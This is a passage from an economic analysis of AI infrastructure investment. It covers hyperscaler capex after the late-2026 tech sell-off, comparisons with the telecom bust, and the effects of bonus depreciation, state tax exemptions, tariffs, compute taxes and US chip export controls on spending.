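Amazon's results followed a similar pattern a day later. Its shares fell by about 7 percent after earnings and revenue missed forecasts, partly because of weak growth in advertising, but it kept its capex guidance of about $220 billion. Asked about the cost of Amazon's plans, chief executive Andy Jassy said that "we can fund this plan" and that the cloud division could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, Fitzgerald reports.

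### The sell-off of November and December 2026

Technology shares fell much more broadly on 5 November. The Nasdaq Composite index lost 5.5 percent and ended the day about 12 percent below its October record, according to The Next Web. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that an index of chip companies fell by as much as 11.2 percent during the day and that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default reached a record. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, which left it slightly below its 5 November level, according to Xinhua.

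Investors were partly reacting to politics. Oreskovic (2026), in *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid*, links the fall in tech share prices to votes against data centres two days earlier. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30 percent of the US data centre capacity expected to open in 2028. A ban on new data centres would reduce investment even if they were highly profitable, and it could raise the return on existing ones by making them scarcer. Investors were also worried about financing and the returns on AI spending, so the fall can't be attributed to any one of these concerns.

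The first revisions came from analysts rather than the firms. *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that by 12 November Wall Street was already trimming its forecasts, while companies that rent out chips said they had customers lined up for years to come.

In December the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence made much larger cuts. It lowered its forecast for the capex of neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, by about 40 percent, from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion in total through 2030. It also lowered its forecasts for data-centre spending by 11 percent for Microsoft and 2 percent for Amazon. *新型態雲端資本支出預測大砍近四成 AI資料中心擴建腳步放緩* (何, 2026) reports these figures and says the analysts blamed difficulties with construction, permits and financing, including high yields on US government bonds.

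The differences between companies fit the view that outside finance matters. Neoclouds depend on lenders far more than Amazon does, and the cut to their forecast was about twenty times as large in percentage terms. The comparison is rough because the neocloud forecast covers several years. Bloomberg Intelligence still expects the capex of neoclouds and hyperscalers to grow by about 40 percent in 2027 and by 7–9 percent in 2028. Wachter and Wachter's June estimates for the five largest firms implied growth of 44 percent in 2027, so the sell-off has affected forecasts for later years more than those for next year.

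No hyperscaler appears to have lowered its guidance since the sell-off. That is weak evidence that their plans are unchanged, because they normally update their guidance only with their quarterly results, and the next are due in early 2027.

### Why plans did not change

Signed contracts probably helped keep spending stable in 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, lists the obligations in Alphabet's latest quarterly filing. Alphabet's purchase commitments alone equal more than four and a half years of capex at the 2026 rate, though they also cover items such as electricity and video rights, and some run past 2031. Alphabet has also guaranteed up to $98.5 billion for other companies' data centres and power equipment. If demand for AI collapsed, it might have to pay those companies' bills just as its own revenue weakened.

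But contracts can only prevent a firm from cutting its spending. They don't explain why Alphabet, Amazon and Meta planned large increases after DeepSeek's release, or why Alphabet and Amazon intend to spend more in 2027.

A shortage of supplier capacity explains more. Suppose firms would like to buy $1,300 billion of equipment in 2027 at current prices, but suppliers can deliver only $1,090 billion. If worse prospects cut demand by 10 percent, firms still want $1,170 billion and will buy everything they can get. Their purchases fall only if demand drops by more than 16 percent. A smaller drop would shorten the queue and perhaps lower prices, but it would not reduce the number of chips delivered.

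Cloud revenue suggests that customers really are waiting for capacity. Google Cloud's growth rose from 82 percent to 103 percent, and growth at Microsoft's Azure has been rising too. If customers had been losing interest, growth should have slowed, unless shortages had been holding it back earlier.

Order backlogs, the value of signed contracts that companies have not yet billed for, also grew. Alphabet's rose from just over $500 billion in July to $567.7 billion at the end of September. Microsoft and Oracle have even larger ones. Backlogs are weaker evidence than revenue because they reflect what customers expected when they signed, and some customers are closely tied to the seller. Alphabet's backlog includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake, and much of Oracle's depends on whether OpenAI can pay.

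Meta doesn't have a large cloud business like those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but it still raised the bottom of its guidance by $5 billion in October. It told investors that its AI system, Muse, was very expensive to run, but that it expected to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which would make it profitable once revenue had grown. Meta's managers have no comparable queue of cloud customers, so they are evidently relying on a belief about future profits.

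At Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, it is hard to separate the effect of managers' beliefs on spending from the effect of the shortage, because managers with customers waiting for capacity have good reason to expect high returns. None of the four episodes clearly brought those managers worse news about their own AI business, so their spending could still respond strongly to expected returns even though their plans did not change.

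### The telecommunications bust

Expected returns collapsed in telecommunications after 2000. In the late 1990s companies laid fibre-optic cables across the United States because they believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was only about doubling each year. That was still very fast, but it left most of the new fibre unused.

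Investment by US network operators roughly halved, from a little under $120 billion in 2000 to a little under $60 billion in 2003, according to the trade association USTelecom. The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, but full-year telecommunications investment still reached a record in 2000, and most of the decline came in 2001 and 2002. If AI spending responds with a similar delay, the sell-off of November 2026 could not yet have affected it.

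Debt made the bust worse. Many of the new carriers had borrowed to build networks that earned little, so they had to stop building when lenders refused them more credit. Global Crossing, which had laid cables between continents, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 owing about $12 billion. WorldCom followed in July with about $41 billion of debt.

But companies in no danger of default also cut their spending. SBC, a profitable regional telephone company, reduced its capex from about $13 billion in 2000 to about $5 billion in 2003. SBC could still borrow, so its cut is better evidence that weaker prospects can reduce investment without a financing crisis. The recession of 2001 and the loss of customers to mobile phones also reduced its need for new equipment.

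AI investment could halve without a comparable fall in demand. On Wachter and Wachter's figures, the five largest hyperscalers will own about $1,430 billion of equipment at the end of 2026. If they then decided they had enough and only replaced the quarter that loses its value each year, they would spend about $357 billion a year. That is 53 percent less than the $755 billion forecast for 2026, but they would be using as much equipment as before.

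Fibre lasts for decades, so a carrier with too much of it could go years without buying more. AI firms would soon have to replace their chips to keep their capacity, which sets a higher minimum for their spending as long as customers keep using what the firms already own. Most hyperscalers also have large profits from other businesses, which the new carriers lacked. CoreWeave and other neoclouds are more like the carriers.

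### Attempts to measure the response directly

Gui and Dai (2026), in *Power Couple?*, estimate how AI investment rises with what AI models can do. They needed the number for a model of AI and renewable energy, and used investment as a stand-in for how much the market values AI. They assumed that

investment = θ × score^λ

Here the score is a region's result on MMMU, a benchmark of university-level questions that combine text and images. θ (theta) reflects the size of the market, and λ (lambda) is the elasticity of investment with respect to the score. Each region has its own estimate of λ, based on one observation a year from 2023 to 2025.

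| Region | Estimated elasticity (λ) | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.46 | −19.3 to 26.2 |
| China | 3.19 | −34.6 to 41.0 |
| European Union | 1.98 | −11.1 to 15.0 |

Taken literally, the US estimate means that a 10 percent higher score goes with 39 percent more investment, but the interval runs from an 84 percent fall to a twelvefold rise.

The intervals are so wide mainly because each region has only three observations. Estimating both θ and λ leaves just one observation's worth of information about how far the data stray from the formula. To allow for this, statisticians multiply the standard error, a measure of an estimate's uncertainty, by 12.7 instead of the usual 2 or so for a large sample. Even with the usual multiplier, the US interval would run from about 0 to 7, too wide to be of much use.

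More years of data would not solve the other problems. Gui and Dai note that people found more uses for AI over the same period, which raised investment independently of the scores and so makes the estimates too high. Leading models were also approaching the maximum score on MMMU, so their scores rose more slowly than their abilities. No European model had an MMMU score for 2023, so Gui and Dai inferred one from a different benchmark. Investment also pays for better models, so some of the relationship runs from investment to scores. Finally, benchmark scores don't measure expected profit, which is what the expected-returns view is about.

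Studies of ordinary companies have done better by asking managers what they expect. In 2016, Nicola Gennaioli, Yueran Ma and Andrei Shleifer used the Duke University survey of finance chiefs to show that companies planned to invest more, and then did, when their finance chiefs expected faster earnings growth. This held even after accounting for each company's stock-market value. In related work in 1993, Olivier Blanchard, Changyong Rhee and Lawrence Summers used US data going back to 1900 and found that share prices had only a limited effect on investment after accounting for profits.

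If hyperscalers behave like these companies, a fall in share prices should affect their spending much less than a fall in cloud growth would. Firms that need to raise money may be an exception.

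## How much tax breaks and subsidies add

A company normally has to deduct the cost of a server from its taxable profit over several years. Bonus depreciation lets it deduct all or much of that cost in the year it buys the server. The total deduction stays the same, so the company gains only by paying some of its tax later.

The US One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 4 July 2025 made full bonus depreciation permanent. According to MUFG's *The OBBBA Made Permanent Changes to the US Tax Code* (2025), this raised the share of equipment costs that a firm can deduct at once from 40 to 100 percent. The law also lets firms deduct domestic research spending immediately, instead of over five years, and it left the corporate tax rate at 21 percent.

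### What an immediate deduction is worth

Under US tax law, computers have a five-year tax life, which in practice spreads the deductions over six tax years. The table shows these deductions for a $100 server and their value on the day of purchase if the firm discounts future money at 8 percent a year.

| Tax year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal deduction, $ | 20.0 | 32.0 | 19.2 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 5.8 | 100 |
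| Value at purchase, $ | 20.0 | 29.6 | 16.5 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 3.9 | 87.6 |

The normal deductions are worth about 88 cents per dollar of cost, and an immediate deduction is worth the full dollar. At a 21 percent tax rate, the 12.4-cent difference saves the firm 2.6 cents per dollar of cost.

To include taxes in the user cost, economists multiply it by

(1 − τz)/(1 − τ)

Here τ (tau) is the tax rate and z is the value of the deductions per dollar of equipment. With normal deductions this comes to 1.033, so the tax raises the user cost by 3.3 percent. With an immediate deduction, z equals 1, the two terms cancel and the tax adds nothing, because the government in effect pays 21 percent of the server's price and takes 21 percent of the income from it. Bonus depreciation therefore lowers the user cost by about 3.2 percent, which raises the desired stock by about 5 percent if the elasticity is −1.5.

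The gain depends heavily on the discount rate. A firm that discounts the deductions at 4 percent gains only 1.4 cents per dollar, which raises its desired stock by 2.7 percent. At the 15 percent that Wachter and Wachter assume for AI equipment, the gain is 4.3 cents and the desired stock rises by 8.3 percent. Lower rates are probably more appropriate for a profitable company, because its tax deductions are much safer than its AI revenue.

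The 2025 law added less than the full 5 percent at first, because it replaced a smaller tax break that was already due to expire in stages.

| Year of purchase | First-year bonus under the old law | Extra saving per dollar from the 2025 law | Change in desired stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 40% | 1.6 cents | +3.0% |
| 2026 | 20% | 2.1 cents | +4.0% |
| 2027 | none | 2.6 cents | +5.0% |

If the five largest hyperscalers wanted 5 percent more equipment than the $2.2 trillion they are expected to own at the end of 2027, the gap would be $110 billion. Closing a third of it in a year would add about $37 billion to their spending, or 3 percent of the capex expected for 2027. By comparison, their capex was expected to grow by $374 billion in 2026.

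The timing of the boom also suggests that tax played a small part. Under the previous law, the bonus fell from 100 percent in 2022 to 80 percent in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in January 2025. Hyperscaler capex rose by 51 percent in 2024 and 69 percent in 2025, mostly while the bonus was shrinking.

### Which parts of a data centre qualify

Bonus depreciation covers new equipment with a tax life of 20 years or less. Servers, chips and networking gear qualify, but the building doesn't, because its tax life is 39 years. BDO's *Data Center Dangers* points out that a data centre combines real estate, industrial infrastructure and technology, which depreciate at different rates. Owners therefore hire specialists to identify parts of the building that can be classified as equipment, such as cooling and electrical systems. RE Cost Seg, which sells this service, estimates that 25 to 39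 percent of a data-centre building's cost can be deducted in the first year.

In Van Nieuwerburgh's figures for an $8.2 billion campus, the building costs $2.2 billion, and these percentages would make $0.5 to $0.9 billion of that immediately deductible. If all the computing equipment and power infrastructure also qualify, the immediate deduction would cover 80 to 84 percent of the campus's total cost.

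An immediate tax deduction saves more on infrastructure than on chips because the normal deductions for infrastructure are spread over more years. House and Shapiro calculate that, at an interest rate of 7 percent, normal deductions have a present value of 89 cents per dollar spent on five-year equipment and 66 cents per dollar spent on fifteen-year equipment. At today's tax rate, deducting the full cost immediately saves 2.3 cents per dollar spent on a server, which is five-year equipment, and 7.2 cents per dollar spent on a fifteen-year power system.

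The 2025 law also created an immediate deduction for buildings used in production, according to PwC's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Act permanently extends 100% bonus depreciation* (2025). Chip factories can use it, but data centres generally can't because they don't make a physical product. The same law raised the tax credit for building chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. These subsidies add little to the supply of compute in 2026, but they could make supply more elastic by the end of the decade.

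Deducting research spending immediately, rather than spreading it over five years, saves a company about 3.6 cents per dollar. Under guidance the US tax authority issued in 2023, a company that used chips for research had to count their yearly depreciation as research spending and spread it over another five years. Compared with those rules and the 40 percent bonus depreciation of early 2025, the new law saves about 4.9 cents per dollar on a research chip, three times as much as on a chip that serves customers.

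### What earlier tax breaks did

Congress introduced bonus depreciation in 2002, at 30 percent of the cost of new equipment. It raised the bonus to 50 percent in 2003 and let it expire at the end of 2004. House and Shapiro used data on 36 types of equipment and buildings to forecast how much firms would have invested in each without the tax break. They then checked whether actual investment exceeded the forecast by more for the types that gained most from the tax break.

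House and Shapiro (2008) find that bonus depreciation greatly increased investment in equipment with tax lives of 15 or 20 years, such as cable lines and power distribution. They estimate a supply elasticity of 6 to 14, somewhat lower than the 10 to 20 in an earlier version of the paper. The 50 percent bonus lowered the cost of twenty-year equipment by almost 5 percent but the cost of computers by only about 1.3 percent, so computers effectively served as part of the comparison group. They conclude that the policy had only modest effects on the whole economy because so few types of equipment benefited much.

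Their result is a poor guide to AI chips for a second reason. A firm that expects to need a power line in three years can buy it early to catch a temporary tax break, and the line will still be nearly new when the firm needs it. A chip bought three years early will have lost much of its value. The 2025 law is also permanent, so firms have no deadline to beat. In House and Shapiro's model, with a supply elasticity of 10, a 1 percent subsidy on equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year raises purchases by about 6.7 percent if it lasts one year and 3.7 percent if it is permanent. With a supply elasticity of 1, the permanent subsidy raises purchases by only 0.8 percent.

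Zwick and Mahon (2017), in *Tax Policy and Heterogeneous Investment Behavior*, used the tax returns of more than 120,000 companies to study the same tax break and a second round that began in 2008. They compared industries that mostly buy long-lived equipment, which gained most from the bonus, with industries that mostly buy short-lived equipment. The bonus raised investment in qualifying equipment by 10.4 percent between 2001 and 2004 and by 16.9 percent between 2008 and 2010.

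Small firms responded 95 percent more strongly than big ones. Firms with little cash also responded far more than firms with plenty. Firms making tax losses, which could use the deduction only in later years, didn't respond at all. This suggests that many managers cared about immediate cash savings rather than the small gain over the equipment's life. In Zwick and Mahon's example, a 50 percent bonus on $1 million of computers cut the first year's tax bill by an extra $140,000, but higher taxes in later years left a gain worth only $20,000.

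The third study, *Lessons from the Biggest Business Tax Cut in US History* (Chodorow-Reich, Zidar and Zwick, 2024), covers a much larger reform. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and raised bonus depreciation from 50 to 100 percent for five years. The paper reviews studies that compared firms with larger and smaller tax cuts, American firms with foreign ones, and actual investment with earlier forecasts. It estimates that the reform raised companies' investment in buildings and equipment by about 11 percent. It also finds that accelerated depreciation produces more investment per dollar of lost tax revenue than some of the law's other provisions. A lower tax rate also rewards companies for equipment they bought years ago, while bonus depreciation applies only to new purchases.

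### Applying the estimates to hyperscalers

Zwick and Mahon found that the largest 5 percent of firms in their sample buy 2.27 percent more equipment a year when deductions become more valuable by one cent per dollar of equipment. Applied to AI, this implies that an increase of 12.4 cents would raise equipment purchases by 28 percent. But the tax rate was 35 percent at the time. At 21 percent, the deduction is worth only about half as much relative to the cost of the equipment, so purchases would rise by about 14 percent.

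They also measured the response as a share of the equipment firms already owned. By that measure, the largest firms' response was in line with earlier studies, which imply that full bonus depreciation would raise yearly investment by 1.6 to 3.3 percent of the existing stock. The five hyperscalers should own about $1,430 billion of equipment at the end of 2026, so they would spend $24 to $47 billion more in 2027, or 2 to 4 percent of their expected total spending that year.

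The lower estimate is more believable because the higher one assumes that if AI leads a firm to double its purchases, the tax break will also lead it to add twice as much as it otherwise would.

Even the lower estimate may be too high for the industry. Zwick and Mahon compare firms within the same year, so their method misses any price increase that affects all of them. If the whole industry's demand for equipment rises 14 percent and the supply elasticity is 1.3, purchases rise only about 3 percent and prices rise 2.5 percent. Many of the firms in these studies were also investing during or just after a recession, when suppliers had spare capacity. The largest firms in the data included companies far smaller than a hyperscaler. The average listed company of the time was big enough for Zwick and Mahon's top tenth, with annual sales of about $1.8 billion, less than Amazon now spends on capex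 in four days.

The firms most likely to need the money may be unable to use the deduction. CoreWeave has been making losses, and a developer such as Anthropic owns few of the chips it uses. They can still benefit if a profitable owner takes the deduction and charges them lower rent. But when capacity is scarce, the owner has little reason to pass on the saving.

### What has happened since July 2025

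The deduction gives profitable hyperscalers a lot of cash up front. If a firm buys $100 billion of qualifying servers in 2026, it can deduct the entire amount that year instead of the $36 billion allowed under the old law, which cuts its 2026 tax bill by about $13 billion. The firm repays most of that through higher taxes over the next five years, so the lasting gain is about $2 billion. As long as its spending keeps growing, though, the tax savings on new purchases more than cover the higher taxes on old ones.

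The cash saved on taxes may matter more in 2026 than the lower user cost, because Amazon, Alphabet and Meta have been spending more than their cash flow. In the earlier illustration, where required returns rise as firms borrow, an extra $100 billion of cash raised purchases by $28 billion. At that rate, saving $13 billion in taxes would raise purchases by nearly $4 billion.

In October 2025 Meta said it expected the law to reduce its US federal cash tax payments significantly in 2025 and later years. It also expected to pay a separate 15 percent minimum tax on large companies' reported profits. This made some of its existing tax benefits less valuable, so it recorded a one-off accounting charge of $15.9 billion. The minimum tax could limit how much the most profitable firms gain from the law, though it lets them deduct equipment at the faster rate.

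None of this shows that the firms spent more because of the law. Three weeks after it passed, Alphabet raised its capex plan for 2025 from $75 billion to $85 billion, but it attributed the increase to demand for cloud services. The law applied to equipment acquired after 19 January 2025, so companies received the larger deduction on purchases they had made before Congress voted. Some may have bought more because they expected the change, but the rest received the larger deduction on purchases they would have made anyway.

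The Joint Committee on Taxation, which estimates the cost of tax bills for Congress, put the cost of permanent bonus depreciation at about $363 billion over ten years. That figure covers every industry and doesn't measure how much investment the tax break adds. There seems to be no published estimate of the law's effect on AI spending.

The law may do more to attract new investors than to change the hyperscalers' plans. CRE Daily's *Data Centers Attract Capital After Game-Changing Tax Reforms* (2025) quotes an executive at the data-centre company H5 who thinks every family office, a firm that invests a rich family's money, should consider data centres because of the deduction. He has an interest in finding buyers, but his view fits Zwick and Mahon's finding that smaller investors respond more. These new investors would still spend little compared with the hyperscalers.

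### Where firms build and how much they build

American states compete for data centres mainly by exempting their equipment from sales tax. Walczak (2025), in *State Taxation of Data Centers*, finds that most states exempt servers, often only if the owner meets development targets, but many also tax the equipment every year as property. The National Taxpayers Union's *Sound Policies, Not Subsidies* counts 38 states that exempt new data-centre equipment or have no general sales tax. It argues that this is normal treatment rather than a subsidy, because 46 states do the same for factory machinery. Losing the exemption would raise the cost of compute by the same amount whether or not it counts as a subsidy.

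For a single site, the sales tax exemption is worth more than bonus depreciation. Northern Virginia has a 6 percent sales tax. If a hyperscaler had to pay it on all its equipment there, its user cost would rise by 6 percent and its desired stock of equipment would fall by 8 percent. The firm would pay the tax again each time it replaced its chips.

Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and its legislature's audit commission, JLARC, has studied the exemption repeatedly. A company generally has to create at least 50 jobs and invest $150 million to qualify, according to Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) reports that about 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption, which saved companies $928 million in the year to June 2023. Virginia Business puts the savings at $685 million for that year and $1 billion for the next.

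JLARC's *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019) found that Virginia's data centre tax exemption had a "sizable influence" on decisions to locate or expand in the state. According to George Mason University (2022), the 2019 study estimated that 90 percent of the economic activity of Virginia's data centres would have disappeared without the exemption. This figure is separate from the share of companies that use the exemption, which is also 90 percent.

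If the estimate is right, investment in Virginia is extremely elastic with respect to the state's sales tax. But we can infer almost nothing from it about the national total, because most of the data centres Virginia lost would presumably have gone to other states. Suppose a company expects a site in Virginia to be 2 percent cheaper than one in Ohio. A 6 percent tax in Virginia alone would move the whole project to Ohio, whereas the same tax in both states would leave it in Virginia with about 8 percent less equipment. A study that compared the two states after Virginia raised its tax would find a huge effect, but most of it would be due to relocation.

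The Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia group that campaigns against the exemption, doubts that companies would leave even now. It argues in *Time's Up* that they will stay for the state's fibre network, its connections between cloud providers and its closeness to large markets. But the companies unanimously told JLARC that ending the exemption would make it harder for Virginia to attract new data centres and keep existing ones. They would lose money if it ended, so their answers are weak evidence. Still, they typically compare costs over 15 to 20 years, long enough for several generations of chips, which makes the threat to build elsewhere more plausible for new sites than for existing ones.

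Electricity supply may now matter more than tax breaks. JLARC found that Virginia's electricity demand would double within ten years if unconstrained, mainly because of data centres, and that it would be difficult to build enough power plants and lines to meet even half of the increase. If more companies want to connect than the grid can serve, the tax exemption mostly raises the profits of those that get a connection. Ending it would shorten the queue for connections before it reduced the number of data centres.

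Virginia's legislature kept the exemption in its 2026 budget and ordered another review, according to The Commonwealth Institute. The Daily Signal's *Data Center Tax Break Under Fire* reports that the review group is due to recommend by 15 December ways to raise revenue from the industry. The exemption expires in 2035, and VACo's *Comprehensive JLARC study on data centers highlights positive impacts to Virginia economy* notes that JLARC's options for legislators included letting it expire to slow the industry's growth. That would probably slow growth within Virginia, but a state that does this to reduce strain on its own grid may shift the strain to a neighbour's.

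### Tariffs on chips and servers

A tariff on imported chips has the opposite effect of a subsidy, and it could easily outweigh bonus depreciation. In April 2025 the US announced a 32 percent tariff on most goods from Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, but nine days later it exempted computers, servers and chips. If the tariff had raised the price of all AI equipment by 32 percent, the desired stock would have fallen by 34 percent, about seven times as much as bonus depreciation adds.

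In January 2026 the United States imposed a 25 percent tariff on some advanced AI chips, but exempted those imported for its data centres. Without the exemption, if the affected chips made up half the cost of a firm's equipment and the full tariff reached the buyer, the firm's user cost would rise by 12.5 percent and its desired stock would fall by 16 percent. On these assumptions, the exemption was worth about three times as much to the hyperscalers as bonus depreciation.

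Chip makers would probably pay part of such a tariff, since Nvidia earns large profits on each chip and could lower its price. But as long as buyers in other countries are also short of chips, Nvidia could sell to them instead, so American buyers would bear most of the cost. Hyperscalers could also avoid the tariff by installing the chips in Canada or Europe. As with a state's sales tax, investment would then fall by more in the United States than in the world as a whole.

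The exemptions don't cover everything in a data centre. In 2025 the US raised its tariffs on steel and aluminium to 50 percent and put the same rate on some copper products. If these metals make up a tenth of the $2.6 billion cost of the building and power infrastructure at Van Nieuwerburgh's campus, and their price rises by the full 50 percent, the campus would cost $130 million (1.6 percent) more. That would cancel about half of what the firm gains from deducting the cost of its servers immediately.

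Uncertainty about tariffs can also change when firms buy. House and Shapiro point out that firms delay investment when they expect a tax increase to be temporary. A firm that expects a tariff next year has the opposite incentive and will try to import its chips before the tariff starts. Suppliers are already sold out, so it could do this only by outbidding other buyers, which could raise chip prices before the tariff takes effect.

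## How far restrictions, export controls and compute taxes reduce spending

A tariff raises the price of chips but doesn't limit how many firms can buy. Governments can also limit how much firms buy, make the eventual profits smaller or less certain, or delay construction. In the contest model, where five firms spend $800 billion competing for a $1 trillion prize, each policy affects spending differently.

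| What the policy changes | Examples | Case | Total outlay | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of compute | compute tax | 10% tax on every firm | unchanged | −9% |
| Expected prize | liability, release approval, possible ban | 20% chance of losing the whole prize | −20% | −20% |
| Quantity allowed | export controls, building moratoria | each firm may buy half as much | −50% | −50% |
| Timing | permits, grid queues | profits arrive a year late | −13% | −13% |

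In this model the five firms together spend four fifths of the prize, whatever compute costs. With a 10 percent tax they still pay $800 billion, but $73 billion of it goes to the government and only $727 billion to suppliers. A 20 percent chance that a new rule will eliminate the prize lowers its expected value to $800 billion, so the firms spend $640 billion. The last row assumes that the required return is 15 percent and that firms must pay for their equipment a year before they can switch it on.

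These results depend heavily on the assumption that the prize is fixed. If more compute makes the market larger, as in the earlier variant of the model, the tax cuts compute by 13 percent and outlay by 5 percent. In Wachter and Wachter's formula, a 20 percent chance that equipment will earn nothing lowers the desired stock by 28 percent.

The tax reduces compute purchases less when supply is scarce. With a supply elasticity of 1.3, suppliers would lower their prices by about 4 percent, and firms would end up with only 5 percent less compute. The risk of a ban may not reduce spending at all if firms' budgets are limited. If no firm can spend more than $100 billion, a 20 percent risk of a ban doesn't change spending, because each firm would still like to spend $128 billion, although lenders might well reduce the limit once they heard about the risk. Firms would also cut back less if they could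 use the equipment for ordinary cloud services after a ban, and more if they expected Congress to decide within a year and preferred to wait.

### Taxes on compute and taxes on output

The effect of a compute tax depends on what the government taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses taxes on electricity and on reserved computing capacity. Developers, companies that deploy AI or data-centre owners could pay these taxes. An electricity tax would encourage firms to use less electricity but would hardly affect investment. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt campus would use about $123 million of electricity a year at full load. Its user cost is roughly $2.5 billion a year, so a 10 percent electricity tax would raise the campus's yearly cost by only half a percent.

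A government could instead tax each calculation the chips perform, or each token (a short piece of text that models read and write). *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) favors the token tax. If a company halves the calculations needed to produce 1,000 tokens, its tax on calculations also halves, even though those tokens replace as much human work as before.

The main difference between a tax on calculations and a token tax, for investment, is that the tax on calculations also covers training and research, which take half or more of leading developers' compute. A token tax falls on what developers sell, so it reduces the winner's profits rather than raising the price of compute. If it took a tenth of those profits, spending in the contest to win them would fall by 10 percent. The two taxes could therefore have quite different effects on spending even if they raised the same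 revenue.

### Export controls and Chinese purchases

China offers the most evidence on quantity limits, because the United States has changed its export controls several times since October 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many Nvidia chips Chinese firms bought legally under each set of rules. The last column gives the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

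| Period | Best Nvidia chips allowed | Chips bought | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800, H800 | 238,000 | 155,000 |
| October 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

After the rules tightened in October 2023, Chinese firms bought about four times as many chips a year, but the computing power they added each year fell slightly. Their spending did not fall. Nvidia's H20 chip earned the company $12–15 billion in 2024, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026). The controls reduced the computing power each dollar bought, much as a tax would, though somewhat less than the table implies, because the H20 has fast memory and runs trained models well. But demand for AI was growing everywhere, so Chinese purchases of computing power would probably have risen a lot without the controls.

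In April 2025 the United States banned the H20 as well. Tencent's capex fell from 19.1 billion yuan in the second quarter to 13 billion in the third (TMTPost's *Tencent Posts Massive Q3 Profit Beat with a 19% Rise*). Tencent's managers said that chip supply had changed, not their strategy (Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Third-Quarter Profit Jumps 19% on Gaming, Advertising, and AI Gains*). They also expected to spend less in 2025 than planned (Deep News' *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*, 2025).

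A shortage of permitted chips can cut a single firm's spending by a third over a few months. But the US rule was only partly responsible. The US government agreed to license the H20 again in July, but the Chinese government told companies not to buy it. The same happened with the more powerful H200. President Trump allowed its export in December 2025, but Chinese companies had not bought any by mid-May 2026.

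Tencent's capex nevertheless reached 81.4 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, more than six times as much as a year earlier, and Alibaba's rose by 60 percent to 50.5 billion (Ganglani 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*). The equipment they received grew by less than their spending, because Tencent had made unusually large advance payments to secure long-term contracts and Alibaba said that higher component prices explained part of its increase. Even so, the controls did not stop Chinese spending from growing over the year.

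Chinese firms had found other sources of compute. ChinaTalk estimates they could use about 2.8 million H100 equivalents in total, though the true number could be between 1.8 and 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Rented in data centres abroad | 1,026,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 |
| Legal imports | 460,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 |

Renting chips abroad was mostly legal for Chinese companies, as Epoch AI notes in its work on chip smuggling. Chinese capex figures leave out the investment in these chips. When ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, uses a cluster that Oracle operates in Malaysia, the chips appear in the accounts of the company that bought them rather than ByteDance's.

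### The rule of 16 November 2026

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department moved to block China's indirect access to advanced computing power. Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced chips to data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and large data centres need one to supply substantial computing power to Chinese customers. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies from China and several other countries must also identify their users.

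Within days, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said that changes in compute policy around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term target for computing capacity and its overall investment plan (Rao, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). This is the most direct statement by a large firm that a restriction could reduce its investment. The assessment was preliminary, and Wu still expected spending to be heaviest in 2027 and the first half of 2028.

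Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company's next model would take longer to train because less advanced compute was available to rent or build abroad (Zheng (2026), in *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*). But Tencent expects its capex to stay near its peak through 2027, and it says Chinese chips can handle inference. Tencent wants to reassure investors, so it may be playing down the damage.

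Chinese chipmakers will struggle to fill the gap quickly. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei, the largest of them, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That share could fall to around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reaches a similar figure for 2026, even assuming that Huawei makes two million chips. If these estimates are right, Chinese firms may keep spending heavily while getting much less compute than they want.

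Export controls have probably reduced worldwide investment very little, because other buyers want the chips that China can't have. Nvidia's revenue rose 103 percent year on year to $115.8 billion in the quarter to October 2026. It forecast $130 billion for the next quarter while assuming no sales of data-centre computing chips to China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The forecast quarter has an extra week, so weekly sales would grow by only about 4 percent.

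### Local opposition and the November 2026 votes

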